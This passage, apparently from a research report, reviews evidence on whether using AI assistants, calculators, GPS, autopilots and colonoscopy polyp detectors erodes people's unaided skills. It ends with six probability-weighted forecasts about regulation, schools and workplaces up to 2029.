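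Schools could still make a decline in written arithmetic hard to reverse. According to the CBS News commentary, pupils in the 1980s learned from teachers who had grown up without calculators, whereas a pupil today may have a teacher who cannot work out 37 + 16 unaided. No study cited here tested teachers. If many teachers cannot do such sums, a government that wanted to bring back written arithmetic would first have to teach it to them.

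## Unaided performance after using AI assistants

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers were testing high-school students who had practised mathematics with a chatbot, much as earlier researchers had tested pupils who used calculators. An AI assistant usually improves people's work while they are using it, so researchers can measure its effect on unaided skill only by taking it away. Many studies of AI and thinking leave the assistant in place or rely on questionnaires. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that people who report making less effort with AI are describing an experience, which is not evidence that they have lost a skill.

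### A chatbot in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classes took part in four 90-minute sessions.

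One group of students practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would solve a problem outright if asked. A second group used a version that worked like a tutor, giving hints without revealing the answer. The control group practised without AI. All three groups then took a test on the topic without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results.

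| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Test without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Students with either chatbot did better on the practice work than the control group, but their practice results were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Those with the guarded tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but seem to have learned no more from them. Bastani and colleagues think that students with the plain chatbot used it as a "crutch", getting answers from it instead of working them out.

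The plain chatbot did more harm than calculators did in Ellington's trials, where pupils' unaided calculation hardly changed. One likely reason is that a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can take the question as written and return a finished solution. GPT-4 also made mistakes, and some students may have learned wrong methods from it. A more accurate chatbot would remove that harm, but students would have less reason to check its work.

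The test covered material the students were just learning, so the lower scores show that they learned less of it. Nothing in the trial suggests that they lost mathematics they already knew.

### Experiments from 2026

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. They randomly chose 191 people to have an AI assistant, which would give the solution if a participant typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. The people who had used AI did worse on these and were less persistent.

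The AI group may have done worse because they had missed practice with fractions. Suddenly losing the AI may also have disrupted their work, while the control group had just worked through 15 problems alone and had nothing to adjust to. Three problems are too few to show whether the AI group would have caught up after ten minutes.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, reports an average loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across a set of trials with 1,222 people, which appears to include this trial. With a loss of that size, the average AI user would do better than only about 34 in 100 of those who had worked without AI.

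The review also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on professional software engineers who were learning a new library, a package of ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. Engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the work significantly faster. An engineer who doesn't understand the library may struggle to spot faults in the code the AI writes with it.

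Other experiments found either no harm or a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people an AI assistant while they learned, then tested everyone under supervision. Access to the assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a 2025 experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that AI helped people while they had it but did not change their later skill.

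All of these are short experiments on small groups. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It compared problems more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised with unsupervised work, without assigning anyone to use AI. Any other cause would have to affect the same kinds of problem in the same unsupervised settings, which rules out many of the broad social changes that confuse the long-run data on arithmetic. FutureEd notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

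### Asking for answers or for explanations

How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it.

| Experiment | Use with the better unaided result | Use with the worse unaided result | Who chose the kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints from a guarded tutor | Plain chatbot | Researchers |
| Trials with 1,222 people | Asking for hints | Asking for solutions | Participants |
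| Shen and Tamkin | Staying engaged with the work | Delegating it | Participants |
| Contractor and Reyes | Asking for explanations | Having it write text | Participants |

The last column limits what the pattern can show. Students who ask for hints may be more interested in the subject, or better at it, than those who ask for the solution, in which case they would have scored higher with any tool. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the two chatbots at random, so theirs is the best evidence that design makes a difference. They found that good design prevented the harm but did not make students learn more than they would have with no AI.

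Cash and colleagues also cite an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people learned about a topic using either Google search or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without either tool. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter, less distinctive and, according to raters, less helpful. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the fact that a search makes people open several pages and put the information together themselves, whereas an AI does this for them.

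However, less effort does not always mean less learning. Lira and colleagues (2025) reported that AI could improve people's writing skill even though it reduced their effort, and Cash and colleagues attribute the benefit to people treating the AI text as an example to imitate. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) found that people also did better later after using AI as a feedback partner. Cash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Learning by imitation makes sense for writing, where a learner who has seen a good cover letter knows what to aim for, but a worked answer to one fraction problem helps less with the next one if the learner has not followed the steps.

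### Colonoscopies with the detector switched off

Most experiments so far have been on people who were still learning. The main evidence that AI can weaken a skill people already have comes from medicine, and the tool was not a language model.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A detector analyses the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. It only recognises images, so the doctor hands over only part of the search. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

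Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. Whether it was used depended on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The detection rate in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% in the three months before the detector arrived (795 procedures) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 procedures), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

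There are several reasons to doubt that the detector caused the fall:

- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.
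- The patients differed in age and sex between the two periods, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but counted age only as above or below 60.
- The two centres with the highest rates before the detector arrived had the largest falls. Rates that are high partly by luck tend to drop back.
- Five of the 19 endoscopists, the only women, did 27% of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance.

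Even with the detector on, the rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had it. After adjustment, this gap was not statistically significant. But a working detector should raise the rate, which suggests that something else, such as the patients or the workload, lowered it that winter. Or the doctors may have become less watchful in every colonoscopy, and the detector made up only part of the difference.

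The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, though these were rare.

### The replies to the Polish study

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. If he is right, patients examined without the AI detector are no better off, but their doctors may need only a reminder to look carefully, rather than practice at recognising flat adenomas.

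van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter with the same title as the study, proposed that the doctors had shifted their skill. With a detector doing the spotting, they may put more attention into exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. The Polish data neither support nor exclude this, because nobody measured those other tasks. The letter recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with it switched off, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for process plants in 1983.

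In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a detector was on, as if the doctors were waiting for its marks. Trainees who learn this way might never develop an expert's way of searching.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that randomised trials should come next. They also suggested that the trials that found detectors useful may have exaggerated the benefit. If doctors in those trials used the detector on some patients and had become worse without it, the comparison group was weaker than ordinary practice.

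### Does the skill come back?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did between 2021 and 2025, first without a detector, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across. The Polish study used a different measure, so only the changes along each row of the table are comparable.

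| Endoscopists | Before the detector | Detector on | Detector off, but in use on other days | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the detector was removed than before it was introduced. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few after the removal. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the removal were 0.93 times the original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The central Polish estimate was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a loss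 of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results fit together if the decline lasts only while doctors are still using the detector on other patients. That would favour Osmani's idea of changed habits. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the detector than without it, and the researchers suspect that some were averse to using it. Doctors who largely ignored the detector would have had nothing to recover from. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the second is not entirely independent of the first.)

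A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors maintained their detection rate in colonoscopies without the AI polyp detector, and the best performers kept improving. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in that study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the detector as with it, and suggested that the detector's marks draw attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that large growths hardly need a detector. They found no evidence of lost skill but advised caution, partly because the doctors used both methods throughout.

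The evidence on trainees is limited but more encouraging than Levartovsky and Kopylov feared. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with and without a detector, and found better quality among those trained with it. The study included only six doctors.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors and AI and found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. He graded that evidence as a "signal", meaning a finding that needs confirming. The Norwegian trial, which was not among the studies he appraised in detail, weakens that evidence.

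### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from *basic cognitive abilities*, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. People learn and maintain skills through practice, so handing that practice to AI puts the skills at risk. Basic abilities underlie many skills, and Cash and colleagues expect them to be more resilient.

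Their argument rests on research into brain training. People who practise a memory game get better at that game, but their general memory hardly improves. A review of this research concluded that even these small changes come mainly from using existing capacity more efficiently. If practice does so little to improve a basic ability, going without practice may also do little to weaken it.

That last step is plausible but not certain. Everyday life may already give working memory all the exercise it can use, so that extra training adds nothing, while removing the everyday demands would still do harm. In the same way, walking an extra mile a day does little for the legs of a healthy person who already walks, but several weeks in bed will weaken them. Cash and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting that schooling is associated with modest gains in basic abilities and treating the effects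 of offloading for decades, or from early childhood, as open questions.

*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over four months. People who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, and their brains still seemed less engaged when they went back to writing unaided. This doesn't settle whether they had become less able to write, because the recordings show how a brain worked on a particular essay, not what it was capable of. Someone who had become bored with the task, or used to making little effort at it, might produce a similar recording.

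If Cash and colleagues are right, the damage is limited to the skills people hand over. People handed mostly arithmetic to calculators, but they can hand a chatbot their writing, programming and much of their reasoning, so this limit protects them much less.

### Would people notice?

Macnamara, a co-author of the Cash paper, and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance may speed up skill decay and hinder learning without users realising it. They reasoned that people whose skills are declining would normally see their work get worse, but with AI the work stays good.

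Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students in the Turkish trial who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, including the high achievers. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. *Cognitive Debt* cites Fernandes and colleagues (2026), who found that AI users at every skill level overestimated their performance, and that those who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

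These are errors of judgement at one moment. To show that people fail to notice a decline, researchers would have to test them repeatedly without AI and ask each time how well they expected to do. The Polish researchers did not ask the doctors this, but the doctors would probably have struggled to notice a decline. Each endoscopist did about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, and would have found adenomas in about ten patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one. A doctor's count varies by that much from one quarter to the next by chance.

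A programmer who doesn't realise that her skill has slipped has no reason to practise, but she also has no reason to trust herself less and hand more work to the AI. Overconfidence could therefore slow a cycle of growing dependence while leaving people badly prepared to work when the AI is unavailable.

### Which links of the loop have evidence

There is good evidence that using AI leads people to practise less. Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time learning, and students on the mathematics platform spent less time on problems. There is also good evidence that practising less lowers skill among learners who use AI to get answers. For people who already have the skill, the evidence comes mainly from the disputed Polish study.

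It is much less certain that lower skill leads people to use AI more. The randomised experiments, like the calculator trials, could not test this because participants did not choose whether to have the tool.

In the logic-puzzle study, people solved puzzles without AI, then could choose to ask AI for help at a cost that the researchers varied at random, then worked without AI again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who asked for help may have solved fewer because they got less practice, or slower solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study could distinguish these explanations because it tested people before they chose, and the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later improvement.

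The same ambiguity affects a survey of 666 people by Gerlich (2025), which *Cognitive Debt* also cites. People who offloaded more thinking scored lower on critical thinking, with a strong correlation of −0.75. *Cognitive Debt* acknowledges, as a weakness of the survey, that weaker critical thinkers may be drawn to AI. If so, lower skill does lead to more use, but a single survey cannot show whether the extra use then lowers the skill further.

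The lower persistence in the fraction experiment suggests one way dependence on AI could reinforce itself. People who give up sooner on their own would presumably turn to AI sooner if they had it. The experiment didn't test this, because participants no longer had the AI at the end.

There is also little evidence on whether any effect grows with time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people judged claims with AI over several weeks. Their accuracy on new claims right after using AI declined each week, while their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. This is closer to growing dependence than anything in the one-day experiments, but boredom with the task could also explain it.

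Most of the studies were too short to show whether people who lose skill then delegate more and lose still more skill. Participants did the fraction problems in a single sitting, the Turkish sessions added up to six hours, and the Polish comparison covered three months of use. The evidence that spans years comes from the mathematics platform and from the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopies, but researchers did not randomly assign people to use AI or go without it in any of these. Employers could fill some of the gap. A software company that already records how much code its programmers delegate would only need to give them a short unaided test twice a year to see whether those whose scores fell went on to delegate more.

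## Comparing the cases, and what they predict for language models

The table gives answers to the four questions for each group of users. The last column gives a judgement about what has happened to their dependence and how good the evidence for that judgement is.

| Case | Does unaided skill fall? | Does lower skill raise use? | Can people reverse the loss? | Does a fallback survive? | Verdict (strength) |
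|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Yes: less precise control, and serious errors when navigating without the computer | Pilots describe it; nobody has measured it | Probably, with practice; hand control returns soonest | Yes: two trained pilots and compulsory simulator exercises | Countered in part (moderate) |
| Everyday GPS users | They learn less about each place; a general loss is possible but small | Unproven; low confidence goes with more use | Untested | Mostly: road signs, maps, other people | Stabilised (weak) |
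| Organisations that rely on satellite signals | Yes, where teaching stopped | Not measured | Yes, if somebody kept the method and equipment | Yes, but the radio beacons are ageing | Countered while funding lasts (moderate) |
| School pupils | Hardly, except perhaps at ages 9 and 10 | No sign of it | Yes, at school age | Yes: lessons and some exams without calculators | Countered (strong for short trials, weaker over years) |
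| Adults' arithmetic | Lower in younger generations in several countries | Not measured | Yes for children; untested for adults | Calculators everywhere; fewer people fluent on paper | Unknown |
| AI users so far | Yes for learners who take answers; disputed for experts | Unproven | Perhaps for experts; untested for learners | Yes, while most workers trained before AI | Unknown |

None of the cases is a proven ratchet, but this is weak reassurance, because nobody has followed enough people for long enough to see whether those who lost skill went on to use the tool more. The closest case is Igloolik, where the young hunters who knew least relied on GPS most and the best teachers were already old. But the teaching there had begun to break down before GPS arrived.

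Some writers claim more than this. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) asserts that GPS dependence compounds, because people whose navigation weakens rely on GPS more and practise less. It cites Dahmani and Bohbot, but their study did not show this. Blashki (2025), in *As AI gets smarter, are we getting dumber?*, moves from drivers and pilots to AI users in a few lines, and reports declines in brain function among frequent GPS users without naming a study. Dahmani and Bohbot tested people in virtual mazes and did not examine their brains.

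Park and colleagues tried to put four of the cases on a single scale of forgetting. They estimated that aviation skills fade slowest and exam knowledge fastest, at rates about 25 times apart. To place GPS on the scale, they treated Dahmani and Bohbot's correlation of −0.68 as a loss of roughly 30% of ability. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, so it can't show how much ability was lost, and this one came from 13 people. The ranking may still be right, since Mengelkoch's pilots also kept their hand-eye skill longer than their memory of procedures.

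The evidence on AI can be misread in the same way. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish that anyone's skill declined. In one survey it cites, Chinese university students rated their own dependence on AI and their own critical thinking.

### What separates the verdicts

In all three cases where dependence was countered, somebody had the authority to require practice or to pay for a backup. The FAA can order airlines to train pilots, and a school can put calculators away for an hour. Nobody has that authority over everyday drivers or adults doing sums. This is the most consistent difference between the six cases, but with so few, several explanations would fit about equally well.

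However, licensing bodies can enforce only the skills they test. US rules require pilots to recover from stalls in a simulator but let airlines decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. Without a rule, concern about losing skills is unlikely to be enough to maintain them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Most of Ebbatson's pilots had the same worry, yet hardly any of the pilots in the NASA study still practised raw-data flying.

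Authorities usually act when a failure is visible and serious. Congress passed a law the year after the Colgan Air crash. A driver who follows GPS along a poor route may never find out, and a doctor who misses a growth may learn of it years later, if at all. The Navy is a partial exception, since it brought back celestial navigation because it feared an attack. But unlike most offices, armed forces employ people to imagine possible failures.

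It also helps if the skill is narrow enough to test. An examiner can count how many dots a pilot strays from a radio beam, or how many answers a pupil gets right in a times tables check. It is harder to score how well a pilot keeps track of a flight or notices a false instrument reading. The NASA study found pilots weakest at those skills, while much of their compulsory training drills specific manoeuvres. Regulators may therefore protect the part of a job that is easiest to examine while the rest declines.

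Whether people learn a skill before or after the tool arrives affects the kind of loss that occurs. Pilots, older drivers and older Americans doing sums all learned the skill first, and most of them kept a good deal of it. Igloolik's younger hunters and Canada's recent undergraduates seem never to have learned it fully. However, the English pupils who grew up with calculators learned arithmetic well, because their teachers kept them practising. Practice probably matters more than order, but anyone who learned before the tool arrived must have practised without it. Cash and colleagues list the effect of earlier skill on later decay as an open question for AI.

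A cheap fallback is easier to keep. An exam without calculators costs little more than one with them, whereas a network of radio beacons costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a second pilot has to be paid for every flight. A cheap fallback can still be poor, as the Naval Academy's three classroom hours probably were.

People who still practise are part of the fallback too, and a model by Lambiotte suggests why their number and skill matter. In his simulations, once everyone uses AI, the few people who go back to working alone start with almost no skill. Their colleagues copy whoever earns more, so they follow only if these few become good before giving up. At the model's standard relearning speed, that happens only when AI-assisted work pays less than about 32% of what unaided expert work pays. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to about 49%.

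Two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can also end up in opposite states. The outcome depends on how skilled the remaining non-users are, because others compare AI with them. An employer who wants to be able to go back to working without AI would therefore do better to keep some strong unaided workers and good teachers than to raise average skill slightly. The model is uncalibrated, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the thresholds.

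### The case for "a calculator for words"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-known defender of the comparison with calculators. In June 2023 he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" and that teaching and assessment would have to change (The Japan Times, 2023). He has also argued that schools overreacted to calculators, and that telling people not to use ChatGPT would leave them unprepared for the future, according to Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024).

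*AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion article in Scientific American, gives the fullest version of this argument. In a survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* in the mid-1970s, 72% of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders (aged 12 or 13). One professor asked what pupils would do when the battery ran out. According to the article, mathematics teaching then became broader and more ambitious, and AI could do the same for writing by adapting to each student's pace and helping those with learning disabilities.

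The philosopher Andy Clark also defends this view in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include things outside the body. On his account, a person and their notebook or chatbot form a larger thinking system, and testing the person alone is like testing a carpenter without a saw.

The calculator trials are the strongest evidence on this side, since the feared loss of skill mostly did not appear. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is only loosely relevant to AI, because cognitive decline may lead people to give up their devices, and those adults had learned to read, write and reason long before they owned any.

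Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, makes the same point about schools: "Math education did not fall apart." A reader replied that mathematics and arithmetic are different and that numeracy is the right measure. The Dutch results support both, since 12-year-olds became worse at written multiplication and better at estimating. Mollick also says schools reached a practical consensus about calculators. That consensus kept written arithmetic in the timetable, so the calculator precedent favours deliberate limits as much as it favours relaxing.

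Willison (2023), a software developer, used the phrase more narrowly in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*. He wanted people to stop treating chatbots as search engines, and advised them to paste in a text and have the model summarise it, reword it or pull out facts. They would still have the original to check against, much as a pupil with a calculator still has the word problem on the page. Willison's version of the analogy is the most defensible, but it covers only a small part of what people now hand over to language models.

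### Where a language model differs from a calculator

A calculator gives the same correct answer to 888 ÷ 8 every time. Willison accepted the objection that a language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, adds that calculators do not invent facts or try to persuade anyone. Two of her five objections, about how companies build the models and whose English they favour, matter for other reasons but have little to do with dependence.

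A tool's reliability affects what its user needs to know. A pupil can trust a calculator's multiplication and concentrate on whether to multiply. Someone who asks a language model for a legal argument has to judge the argument, which takes much of the skill needed to write one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* presents this as a problem for Clark's view. In Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 thought experiment, a notebook counts as part of a man's mind partly because he trusts it without checking. A careful user of a language model should not trust it that way. Models are more accurate now than when researchers ran the tests behind this argument, so users will meet fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

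AI also differs from calculators in the range of tasks it can do. Grace Liu, first author of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, acknowledged in Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) that calculators might cause similar declines, but she studies AI because people can use it to offload reasoning in many fields. Her team's third experiment supports this distinction, because people who had used AI did worse afterwards on reading comprehension, which a calculator can't do for them.

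Her second experiment, with 667 people, partly resolves an earlier doubt about how people use AI. According to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, about 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they did worst once the AI was gone. They had scored the same as the other users on a test beforehand, so they were not simply weaker at fractions, but they could still have differed in ways that a short, easy test would miss.

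A trial with 487 management consultants is closer to office work. *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026), an essay by a business adviser, reports that researchers gave some of the consultants ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside their expertise. This group outscored the control group on all three tasks, but tests without the tool gave no evidence that they had learned the skill. Neely concludes that older tools carried out a skill the user already had, whereas generative AI performs it for people who lack it. This contrast is too sharp, since a till does sums for cashiers who cannot do them, and the consultants lost no skill they had before. His worry applies better to junior staff, whose managers may take good AI-assisted work as a sign that they are learning.

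People may learn more from AI in other workplaces. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI's help. Perhaps people learn more from AI when they do the same job every day than when they do a single task in an unfamiliar field.

Calculators also changed slowly, so schools had decades to settle what pupils should still do by hand. AI is changing faster. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a skilled person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a doubling in this length about every seven months since 2019, for tasks that models complete half the time. More recently, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous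 AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At four months, the length would double nine times during a three-year degree, a roughly 500-fold increase. The trend may not last, and it rests mainly on software tasks, but if it does, a course designed around what AI could not do in the first year would be out of date by the third.

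People also took up generative AI quickly. A US survey found that 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted the personal computer three years after it appeared.

Finally, schools decided how often pupils used calculators, while some employers now push staff to use AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which workplaces reward people for using AI as much as possible whether or not the results improve. In the small model of skill and habit, this is the reverse of a rule requiring hand work. If a firm made everyone delegate 90% of their tasks, the rule alone, without any loop, would bring its experts down to the same low level of skill as its beginners, 0.18, and keep them there.

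### Does lost skill matter once the tool is good enough?

At Harvard, Altman gave the example of the sine function, which few people would want to calculate by hand again. The argument generalises well. If a tool does a task better than people ever did, practising the task wastes their time, and a rule that forces them to practise makes their work worse in the meantime.

This is mostly right for calculators because they fail rarely and obviously. The screen goes blank, only one person is affected, and another calculator is usually within reach.

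GPS jamming affects every aircraft in an area at once, and spoofing may give no warning. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected just when flying was unusually hard, leaving the co-pilots in control. A good average record gives little protection against failures that affect many people at once, go unnoticed or happen at the worst time.

Language models can fail in all of these ways. An outage at one provider could stop work in thousands of offices, and a confidently worded wrong answer, like a spoofed GPS position, can look correct. Models are also more likely to fail on unusual problems, which users have the least practice solving.

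An invented example shows how far the argument holds. An AI drafts 1,000 contracts, and 50 contain a serious error. A skilled lawyer catches 80% of the errors and misses ten. Some years later the AI makes only ten errors per 1,000 contracts, but the lawyer is out of practice, catches 20% and misses eight. The clients are slightly better off, although the lawyer is much less skilled. Then a new law leads to 100 contracts of an unfamiliar kind, and the AI gets 30 of them wrong. The lawyer misses 24 of these errors, but would have missed only six before falling out of practice.

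A firm could respond by having a second AI check the first. Airliners similarly fall back on ground stations, which work because they do not share the satellites' weaknesses. A second model would help only to the extent that it made different mistakes, and it may not if both models learned from much the same text. If its mistakes did differ, the firm would need less human skill, but it would still need somebody who could tell which model was right when they disagreed.

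Losing a skill is acceptable where failures are rare, obvious and easy to work around, as with formatting a list of references, but dangerous where an error looks like a correct answer and harms someone else. Most professional work includes both kinds of task, so a single rule for all of it would either require unnecessary practice or leave people unprepared.

### Six predictions

The conditions that separated the older cases apply differently to the places where people use language models.

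| Condition | Licensed professions | Schools | Unlicensed office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is failure visible and costly? | Costly, but often seen late | Visible in supervised tests | Often hidden in finished work |
| Can one body insist on practice? | Yes | Yes | Only the employer |
| Is the skill narrow and testable? | Some of it | Arithmetic more than essay writing | Seldom |
| Did people learn before the tool came? | Most current practitioners did | No | Older staff did; many recruits did not |
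| Is a fallback cheap to keep? | It takes staff time | Yes, a supervised exam | Fairly cheap, but it is nobody's job |

These forecasts date from late November 2026. The percentages are judgements about how well each precedent fits.

1. By 31 December 2029, no national medical regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union, and no US state medical board, will require practising doctors to pass a regular test without AI in order to keep their licence (85%). The precedent is aviation, where an expert team reported weaknesses in 1996 and compulsory training in stalls and hand flying took full effect only in 2019, after fatal crashes. Advice to practise without AI should come much sooner, as it did for pilots. A well-publicised run of missed cancers would be the likeliest reason for this forecast to fail.

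2. The first study to test at least 50 experienced professionals without AI, both before they start using it and at least a year later, will find an average loss of less than 0.3 standard deviations (60%, if anyone publishes such a study by 31 December 2029). The older drivers and the experienced Norwegian endoscopists are the encouraging precedents, while the long-haul pilots, with their larger errors, point the other way.

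3. By September 2028, New York City will allow AI in lessons for at least one grade from sixth to eighth while still barring it up to third grade (60%). Nautilus' *Mere Minutes With AI Causes a Sharp Drop in Persistence* reports that the city's schools barred around 600,000 pupils, from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade, from using AI in September 2026. The precedent is England's calculator rules, which loosen as pupils get older. A change of mayor or schools chancellor could matter more than any evidence about learning.

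4. The first randomised trial of a chatbot to last a full school year, with teachers reserving regular lessons for work without AI, will find a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction on tests taken without it (70%, if anyone publishes one by 31 December 2029). Calculators had effects of about that size or smaller when teachers kept written arithmetic going. If pupils can also use an unrestricted chatbot for homework, a larger loss is more likely, because the teacher no longer controls how much practice they get.

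5. By 31 December 2028, no representative survey of large employers will find that more than one in ten regularly test their office staff without AI (85%). Nobody tests drivers' sense of direction, because nobody is responsible for it. Even some airlines, which have regulators and detailed flight recordings, admitted in the 2025 survey that they knew little about their pilots' hand flying.

6. By 31 December 2029, a peer-reviewed study will show that office workers whose unaided scores fell went on to hand more of their work to AI than colleagues whose scores held up (30%). Nobody has shown the equivalent for GPS, despite about two decades of research on it. The low figure mostly reflects how seldom anyone runs such a study. If a dependence ratchet exists, new recruits to unlicensed office work are where it is likeliest to appear, since many start with the tool, their mistakes are easy to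 miss, and some employers reward them for using it more.
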